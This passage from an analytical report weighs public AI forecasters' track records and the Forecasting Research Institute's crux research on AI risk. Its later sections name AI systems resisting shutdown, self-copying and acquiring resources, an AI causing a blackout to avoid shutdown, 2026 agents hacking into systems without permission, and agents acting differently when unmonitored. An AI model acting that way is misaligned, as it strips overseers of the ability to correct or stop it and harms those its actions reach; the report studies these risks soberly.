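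Brooks's clearest success was on self-driving cars. In 2018, when many companies were promising far more, he predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. Waymo, the market leader, served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026. *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* (Brooks, 2026) therefore marks the prediction correct 18 months early.

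Another of Brooks's predictions looks wrong. He said that no major American city would have a driverless taxi service with a free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, and Waymo appears to offer one already. Brooks objects that Waymo's cars still depend on people, including remote staff who can give them commands and gig workers who shut doors passengers left open. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars blocked junctions while they waited for staff to confirm what to do at dark traffic lights. His objection is a fair criticism of what the companies had promised. But he accepts remotely assisted taxis when he grades his 50-city prediction, and by the same standard the 2032 prediction has failed.

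Brooks also predicted that a generally recognised "next big thing" beyond deep learning would emerge between 2023 and 2027. He counts large language models as fulfilling this prediction, although he admits that he did not foresee them and was lucky with the date. But these models are a form of deep learning, so someone who predicted in 2018 that deep learning would remain the leading approach has a better claim to have been right.

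Many of Brooks's predictions are that something will happen "no earlier than" a certain year, so slow progress can never refute them. He now thinks his dates for people on Mars were wildly optimistic, but still expects to mark them "not wrong". In 2018 he almost included a prediction of when bitcoin would fall to $200, but left it out because he knew little about the subject. That was sensible, but choices like this keep an author's least certain guesses out of the published list. His record is good evidence that robots and vehicles spread slowly, but weaker evidence about what software will be able to do.

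Gary Marcus credited himself with 16 correct predictions out of 17 for 2025. He had predicted, for instance, that AGI would not arrive that year, that language models would keep making things up, and that AI would replace less than 10% of the workforce. Few well-informed people would have disagreed. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that AI would surpass almost all humans at almost everything by 2026 or 2027, so even he had no reason to be surprised when AGI did not arrive in 2025.

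Some of Marcus's predictions contradicted ones that other public figures had made. The Forecasting Research Institute quotes Elon Musk, who wrote in December 2024 that it was increasingly likely that AI would surpass any single human by the end of 2025. Marcus predicted that it would not, and he was right. Marcus also expected AI to replace few radiologists, whereas Geoffrey Hinton had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training them because AI would do better within five years, or perhaps ten. Radiologists were still in short supply in 2025.

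Marcus took a greater risk in 2022, when he offered Musk a bet that AI would be unable to do five things in 2029. One was to convert any proof in the mathematical literature into a form that a computer could check. This prediction now looks poor, since Claude has written a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in Lean, although writing an original proof isn't quite the task he described. Another was to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, and he may well be right about that.

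Yann LeCun does not publish a record of how his predictions turned out, so his critics have mostly chosen which of his claims to check. The one they cite most often is from a podcast in January 2022. LeCun said that an object on a table obviously moves when you push the table, but that no model trained only on text would ever learn this, not even a "GPT-5000". People who believed in larger models disagreed, and by the end of that year OpenAI's GPT-3.5 could correctly say what happens to the object. LeCun can reply that a correct answer doesn't prove understanding, but that would make his claim much harder to test than it sounded.

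In 2023 he gave a mathematical reason to expect language models to fail. They write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability e of taking the answer off course, the chance that an answer of n tokens is correct is:

P(correct) = (1 − e)^n

With an error rate of 0.1% per token, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct about 37% of the time, and one of 10,000 tokens less than 0.005% of the time. LeCun concluded that the problem could not be fixed without a major redesign. But the formula holds only if the model never corrects a mistake. Newer models check and revise their work, and Lean rejects any invalid step, which is how a proof of 17 million lines could be correct.

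LeCun has also made good predictions that others doubted. In 2016, when DeepMind and others were working hard on learning by trial and error, he argued that machines would learn mostly by predicting missing parts of unlabelled data. Language models do learn mostly this way, although trial and error has since become more important. It is too early to judge his January 2025 claim that within five years nobody sensible would use language models as the core of an AI system.

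### Public figures who expected more

The best-known critique of a pessimist's record is *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), by the AI governance researcher Ben Garfinkel. He argued that people in the effective altruism movement gave too much weight to Eliezer Yudkowsky's very high estimates of AI risk. In 1999 Yudkowsky expected advanced nanotechnology by 2010 and thought it would probably cause human extinction. In 2001 he thought his small team could build an AI that would surpass humans between 2005 and 2020, probably around 2008 or 2010.

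Hardly any experts would have agreed with either prediction, so both count, and both were badly wrong. Garfinkel also cites Yudkowsky's 2008 debate with the economist Robin Hanson, in which Yudkowsky argued that a small project could suddenly leap ahead of the rest of the world without much computing power. Since then, progress has required enormous computing power, and several companies have kept pace with one another.

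Critics of the essay objected that Garfinkel had chosen his examples selectively. Yudkowsky was only about 20 when he wrote about nanotechnology, as Garfinkel acknowledges, and has since disowned much of his early work. He also warned about AI risk long before most researchers took it seriously. Anyone who makes hundreds of claims over 25 years will get some badly wrong, so a list of failures can't show how often Yudkowsky is right. The examples are still a reason not to adopt his estimates on trust, because he has been very confident and very wrong about a technological apocalypse.

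One of Yudkowsky's later forecasts was better. In 2021 he gave at least a 16% chance that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while Paul Christiano, who expected smoother progress, gave 8%. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in time, which favours Yudkowsky's forecast over Christiano's by at least 2 to 1 and over the tournament superforecasters' 2.3% by about 7 to 1. As far as his stated minimum shows, though, Yudkowsky also thought AI would probably not win gold by then.

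Williams reports that after the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, Yudkowsky wrote that people had named this result in advance as "the obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI". The philosopher Nick Bostrom did use the hypothesis in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* to illustrate how a harmless goal could lead to destructive behaviour. In his story, an AI asked to prove it turns the solar system into computing hardware. The story can't count as a successful forecast, because it gives no date or probability and does not imply that any AI able to find a proof would be dangerous.

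The table shows how some of the clearest claims on both sides did on the same test. Results are as of December 2026, and the last column lists who has graded each claim or proposed it as a test.

| Claim | What a rival expected | Result | Who graded or proposed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis in 50 big US cities before 2028 | Much faster expansion | Almost certainly right | Brooks |
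| Brooks, 2018: no driverless taxis with free choice of stops before 2032 | Such a service within a few years | Wrong if remotely assisted cars count | Brooks, who says the cars still depend on people |
| Marcus, 2025: no AGI that year | Musk: AI would probably surpass any single human by the end of 2025 | Right | Marcus |
| Marcus, 2022: AI unable to convert published proofs for computer checking in 2029 | AI would learn to do it | Open, but looks doubtful | Marcus, as a bet |
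| LeCun, 2022: no text-only model will learn that objects move with a table | Larger models would learn it | Wrong, if answering the question counts | His critics |
| Yudkowsky, 1999: nanotechnology by 2010, probably followed by extinction | No such technology by then | Wrong | Garfinkel |
| Yudkowsky, 2021: at least 16% for Olympiad gold by 2025 | Christiano: 8% | Gold in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky | Yudkowsky and Christiano, in advance |

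These are only a few memorable claims from long careers, so adding up each person's successes would repeat the mistake Garfinkel's critics complained about. All but one concern what AI or its products can do, rather than how much harm they will cause. The exception, Yudkowsky's forecast of extinction, was about nanotechnology.

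## Which events in the next few years could tell the two sides apart?

Correct predictions about AI progress are only weak evidence about AI's danger. Cruxes, questions whose answers would change someone's estimate of the risk itself, are more useful. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute paid 22 people who disagreed about AI to look for cruxes that would resolve by 2030. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes what the participants found, and the journal Risk Analysis published a peer-reviewed version in 2025.

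The 11 sceptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had put the risk of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1% in the 2022 tournament. The 11 concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers, many of them recommended by Open Philanthropy, which funded the project. Over eight weeks, the sceptics' median estimate of the risk of existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%.

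The project defined existential catastrophe more narrowly than this report does. It counted only extinction, or a collapse that kept the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Permanent rule by AI over billions of living people would not count. One concerned participant lowered their forecast from 65% to 55% after giving more weight to the possibility that an AI would take over without killing everyone, at least at first.

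The narrow definition does not explain most of the disagreement. When the organisers asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within five years, the two sides' medians were 32% and 1%.

### How the groups looked for cruxes

The participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas for forecasting questions, partly in one-on-one video calls between members of opposite groups. Every two weeks the organisers turned about 11 of the best into questions. Participants spent up to ten minutes on each of 33 questions, and about an hour on each of four that seemed especially promising. They estimated how likely each event was, and how high the risk of existential catastrophe would be if it happened.

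The organisers then ranked the questions by two measures. Value of information is how much a person expects the answer to improve their own forecast of catastrophe, measured by the logarithmic score. Value of discrimination is how much the answer should reduce the disagreement between two people.

The table shows some of the strongest questions and others that later events have made interesting. For comparison, the groups' initial median forecasts of existential catastrophe were 25% and 0.1%.

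| Event by 2030 | Chance it happens (concerned / sceptics) | Risk of catastrophe if it does (concerned / sceptics) | State in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | Open |
| Three of five named AI safety researchers halve their risk estimates | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.1% | Open |
| The median superforecaster gives at least 5% for extinction from AI by 2100 | 30% / 5% | 28% / 1% | Open |
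| AI causes two disasters, the second larger than the first | 5% / 0.25% | 17% / 1.3% | Open |
| A developer tries to disable its own AI after it seeks power | 30% / 5% | 30% / 0.2% | Unclear |
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% / 19% | 26% / 0.2% | Open, but looks likely |
| AI finds the key steps in solving a famous open mathematics problem | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | Has happened, though a panel must confirm it |

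The question about METR was the best at reducing disagreement. Of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant, 49 would have expected it to bring their views closer together than any other question resolving by 2030 would. For each group, the most informative question was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The median sceptic would not change their view if leading safety researchers became less worried.

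Some popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median member of each group would not change their estimate of the risk if American economic growth averaged 4%, or if a law required companies to test AI before releasing it.

### Why one answer closes so little of the gap

A person's present estimate must equal the weighted average of the estimates they would hold after each answer:

P(U) = P(C) × P(U|C) + P(not C) × P(U|not C)

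Here U is the catastrophe and C is the crux event. Someone who expects to be more worried, on average, after learning whether C happened should already be more worried now.

Rosenberg and colleagues describe two participants, whom they call Yael and Blake. Yael, who was concerned, gave a 31.5% chance that METR would find the dangerous abilities. Her risk estimate would be 30.5% if it did and 19.4% if it did not. Her estimate at the time was 22.9%, the average of those two figures weighted by their probabilities (0.315 × 30.5% + 0.685 × 19.4%). Blake, a sceptic, gave the same finding a 15% chance, and his risk estimate of 0.2% would hardly change either way.

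The two sides therefore started 22.7 percentage points apart. A "yes" would widen the gap to about 30.3 points, and a "no" would narrow it to 19.2. The organisers combined the two sides' estimates of how likely a "yes" was by taking the geometric mean of their odds, which gives 22.2%.

Rosenberg and colleagues say the expected gap is then 21.48 points, a reduction of 5.35%. The 5.35% figure is right for their logarithmic measure of disagreement, but not for the gap in percentage points. Weighting the gaps of 30.3 and 19.2 points directly gives 21.7 points, a reduction of about 4.5%. On either measure, about 95% of the disagreement would remain.

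Even this small convergence depends on Yael and Blake disagreeing about how likely the event is. The expected gap stays at 22.7 points using Yael's probability of 31.5%, but falls to 20.9 using Blake's 15%, because he thinks she will probably get the answer that makes her less worried.

An unlikely crux moves people even less in expectation, however shocking the event would be. The question about two disasters required AI to cause at least 10,000 deaths or $1 billion in damage within three days, and then at least 100,000 deaths or $10 billion in damage within the next three years. Suppose a sceptic has exactly the group's median views, so that this would raise her estimate from 0.1% to 1.3%, but she gives it only a 0.25% chance. If it does not happen, her estimate must be:

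(0.1% − 0.0025 × 1.3%) / 0.9975 ≈ 0.097%

She is therefore 99.75% confident that she will lower her estimate by 0.003 percentage points. By the same arithmetic, someone whose estimate is 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance that it will ever reach 1%. Someone whose estimate is exactly 0% can't name any possible event that would raise it.

These calculations depend on people knowing how they would react, which is doubtful. After ten minutes' thought, the median concerned participant said their estimate of the risk would be 37% if the two disasters happened. After an hour's thought, the median was 17%. The concerned group also expected new AI policies to change their estimates little, but three of the six who lowered their estimates during the project did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously.

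### Why did they still disagree?

Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain their disagreement. The median sceptic had spent 80 hours on the project. Such exercises often end without agreement. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had worked with an opponent reported that beliefs had changed, 24% said they had not, and 41% said it was complicated.

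Different expectations about the next few years don't explain much of the disagreement either, at least on the questions the groups found. The organisers may have missed better questions, and seven years is a small part of the time until 2100.

Longer-term expectations matter more. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work. But the concerned group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Sceptics expected some important tasks to still need people, robots to lag behind software, and society to hold back some powerful systems.

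The groups also started from different defaults. Sceptics thought extinction unlikely because many things would have to go wrong for humanity to die out. Concerned participants saw survival alongside much smarter machines as uncertain, since it would require many things to go right. Multiplying the probabilities of many conditions can make either outcome look improbable, depending on which outcome is assumed to require them.

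Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disagreed about how to interpret this. One suggested that the concerned group relied on theory because anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why the future will differ from the past. Another agreed but replied that long arguments about the future are usually wrong, and that such an argument is probably not good enough if it fails to persuade smart people with good forecasting records. Both points seem reasonable, but neither shows whether the theory is correct.

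### What has happened since 2023?

Most of the questions won't resolve until 2030, but the one about mathematics has almost certainly resolved "yes". It required an AI to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, an open Millennium Prize problem or one of the unsolved problems on David Hilbert's list of 1900. The Riemann hypothesis was on both lists. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers only has to agree that the key steps came from an AI, whereas the expert panel's question about the Millennium problems requires the Clay institute to accept the proof.

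The sceptics had thought this more likely than the concerned group did, at 20% against 10%. It was also a poor crux, since the median sceptic's risk estimate would be 0.12% after a "yes" and 0.10% after a "no", while the concerned group's would be slightly lower after a "yes". Most of these participants had said in advance that such a result would tell them little, though Eliezer Yudkowsky may regard the proof as a sign of danger.

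AI models have also roughly matched superforecasters on one benchmark, so the forecasting question may well resolve "yes" too. The official comparison, though, is with the median forecast of a ten-person team in 2030, which is harder to beat than a typical member's forecast.

The METR question remains the one to watch. The median forecast for a "yes" is 25% in the concerned group and 1% among the sceptics. A "yes" would therefore favour the concerned group by 25 to 1, while a "no" would favour the sceptics by only about 1.3 to 1. These ratios apply to the groups' expectations about what AI will be able to do by 2030, and only indirectly to their estimates of catastrophe.

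Two evaluators could also agree about everything a model did and still disagree about whether the event has happened. One sceptic pointed out that a model might have all three abilities "only barely". On another forum where the Forecasting Research Institute posted its summary, a reader complained that, under one interpretation, one condition would be much harder than the rest for leading models, which need specialised hardware. A human would need a team of engineers to do the same thing.

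### Harm events and blocked releases

AI disasters far smaller than a catastrophe are likely to come before any catastrophe. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel, superforecasters and the public how likely AI was to cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median estimates were 62% for experts, 70% for superforecasters and 35% for the public.

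Experts and superforecasters both thought that if such an event happens by 2050, there is an even chance it happens by 2035 and apparently a one in four chance it happens by 2031. Multiplying the medians gives a rough overall probability of 16% to 18% by 2031 and 31% to 35% by 2035. Forecasters most often expected the cause to be AI errors in critical infrastructure or a cyberattack.

A harm event would refute anyone who says AI will never do serious damage, but it would hardly distinguish between superforecasters and AI experts. Superforecasters gave a far lower risk of catastrophe than the experts in 2022, but a slightly higher probability of a harm event. If one happened by 2035, it would favour the superforecasters' forecast by about 1.1 to 1. A harm event also requires only 50 deaths, whereas a catastrophe would kill at least 800 million people.

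The cause of an event would matter more than the fact that it happened. If a faulty program cut power to a hospital, sceptics and worried people would both see a familiar kind of accident. But if an AI caused the blackout to stop its operators from shutting it down, that would support the claim that AI systems can develop dangerous aims. A good forecasting question should therefore cover the cause as well as the number of deaths.

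In the survey, experts and superforecasters also forecast when the United States, the United Kingdom or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. Both groups gave a 50% chance by 2030. Experts gave a 25% chance by 2028 and a 75% chance by 2034.

On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count because the question was about blocking a release, and Anthropic had already released both models. A question about restricting access to a leading model might have resolved "yes" almost at once.

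As with the Millennium problems, who looks right could depend on the exact wording. A forecaster who gave 90% because she expected governments to intervene soon would look almost right under the broader wording, but badly wrong under the actual wording if no government blocks a release by 2030.

A blocked release could also support either side, because a government might act after finding a dangerous ability or because it is cautious and likely to prevent disasters. In the 2023 project, the concerned group's median estimate of the risk was 18% if the United States adopted at least five of 12 proposed AI policies and 28% if it did not, while the sceptics' estimate would barely change. Some participants, however, thought such laws might be a response to alarming events.

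### Do the incidents of 2026 favour either side?

In several incidents disclosed in 2026, AI agents entered computer systems without permission. The 2023 question about developers disabling their own AI listed autonomous hacking among "power-seeking" behaviours, so the incidents seem to meet that part of the question.

To qualify under the question, a case must also involve a developer trying to disable or destroy an AI system because of what it did, and the system must have cost at least $10 million to develop. Stopping a single agent while continuing to offer the underlying model would probably not be enough. A qualifying case would favour the concerned group's forecast over the sceptics' by 6 to 1, since the concerned group put the chance of one at 30% and the sceptics put it at 5%.

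That would be evidence about how AI agents behave. But the median sceptic would then put the risk of existential catastrophe at only 0.2%, while the median concerned participant would put it at 30%. The event would support the concerned group's expectations but leave the two groups further apart in percentage points.

The incidents also fit the sceptics' prediction that problems would become visible early, while people could still respond, and the damage so far has been limited. Yann LeCun's explanation of leaky sandboxes also fits them. On balance, the incidents seem to slightly favour the worried side on whether AI will cross boundaries its developers meant to enforce. They are much weaker evidence that AI will seek lasting power or cause a catastrophe.

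The number of incidents could rise even as each agent became safer, because companies now run far more agents than they did in 2023 and may have become better at noticing and reporting misbehaviour. The number of rule violations per million tasks would be more informative. If it fell as agents became more capable, that would favour people who expect ordinary engineering to solve the problem. It would also help to know whether agents stop when told to, and whether they pursue the same unwanted aim across unrelated tasks.

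### Why do bets on extinction need payment in advance?

A bet gives people a reason to state what they believe, but an ordinary bet on extinction is worthless to the pessimist, who would lose money if humanity survived and couldn't collect if it died out.

In 2017, the economist Bryan Caplan and Eliezer Yudkowsky got around this by having the optimist pay first, so the pessimist could use the money before any catastrophe. Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if AI had not ended the world by 1 January 2030.

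The terms amount to a loan at about 5.5% a year above inflation, since money growing at that rate doubles in 13 years. Whether Yudkowsky should expect to gain depends on how he values later payments. If he treats them as worth 2% less for each year of delay, he should expect to gain when the risk of doom by 2030 is above about 35%. At 4% a year, the threshold is about 17%. So his acceptance doesn't show exactly how likely he thinks doom is.

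Caplan's acceptance reveals even less. If he would otherwise have saved the $100, the end of the world would wipe out those savings too, so he should compare only the returns he would get if the world survives. He could sensibly make this loan even if he thought doom fairly likely, as long as he trusted Yudkowsky to repay it. If Yudkowsky does repay him in 2030, that will be evidence against a high risk up to that date, but not after it.

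If a catastrophe killed a tenth of humanity, there would still be people to settle bets, so payment in advance would be less essential. But the pessimist would have good reason to ask for some of the payment early, because courts and banks might not be working afterwards and money might buy very little.

### What can interest rates reveal?

Anyone who expects the world to end soon can make a similar bet by borrowing from a bank and spending the money. If many people did this, or stopped saving for retirement, lenders would be able to charge more. In 2023, the economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish used this idea to argue that financial markets did not expect transformative AI soon, whether safe or unsafe. A standard approximation is:

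r ≈ ρ + h + θg

- r is the real interest rate, meaning the rate after inflation.
- ρ is people's impatience to spend now.
- h is the annual hazard of extinction.
- g is the expected yearly growth in consumption per person.
- θ measures how quickly extra spending loses its value as people get richer.

If everyone shared Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% risk over a decade, the annual hazard h would be about 1%, which should raise the real interest rate by about one percentage point. That shift might be visible. But the 2022 tournament's AI experts expected an extinction hazard of only about 0.05% a year between 2030 and 2050. That would add 0.05 percentage points, which ordinary changes in government borrowing or central bank policy would easily hide.

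Low interest rates could count against the claim that investors expect doom soon, but they can't be used to distinguish a 3% risk by 2100 from a 0.38% one. A rise would also be ambiguous, because rapid growth from safe AI would push rates up too. If most people expected to survive the disaster, rates could even fall, because they might save more to prepare for it.

The value of low interest rates as evidence also depends on how well informed investors are. Investors who correctly foresaw extinction could not ordinarily profit from it unless others came to share their fear early enough to move asset prices. They would therefore have less incentive to correct the market than if they had spotted a badly run company.

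### A template for a fair near-term denial

A denial that AI will cause a catastrophe by 2030 can still be a fair forecast. To make it one, the speaker would need to write down the following before the events:

- **Outcome:** AI causes the deaths of more than 10% of living people within five years, with all the deaths before the deadline.
- **Cause:** more than 80% of a named panel, half chosen by each side, agree that the deaths would not have occurred without AI developed after 2022. (The 2023 project used a similar test, but its funder's researchers made up the panel.)
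- **Deadline:** 31 December 2030.
- **Probability:** an exact number above zero, such as 0.01%.
- **Later risk:** a separate number for 2100, such as 1%, so that nobody mistakes a short-term forecast for a permanent one.
- **Nearer tests:** at least ten events that could happen by 2030, with probabilities from the speaker and from a named opponent who disagrees.
- **Cruxes:** the speaker's estimate for 2100 after each possible answer to the most important tests.

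The speaker's estimates should also be consistent with each other. Suppose the speaker gives a 5% chance that METR will find the three dangerous abilities, and says that finding them would raise the 2100 estimate from 1% to 3%. If METR does not find them by the deadline, the estimate must fall to about 0.9%, because 0.05 × 3% + 0.95 × 0.9% is about 1%.

The two sides should be judged mostly on the nearer tests, since reaching 2030 without a catastrophe would barely distinguish a forecast of 0.01% from one of 1%. A single "no" on a question like METR's favours the sceptic by only about 1.3 to 1, but ten independent ones would do so by about 16 to 1. In practice the events would be related, so the two sides should choose tests that depend on different things, such as what AI can do, how agents behave when nothing indicates that they are being monitored, and how quickly companies fix known faults.

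A short public version could read: "I think there is a 0.01% chance that AI kills more than a tenth of humanity by the end of 2030, and a 1% chance by 2100. I also think there is a 5% chance that independent testers will find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. If they do, I will raise my estimate for 2100 to 3%."
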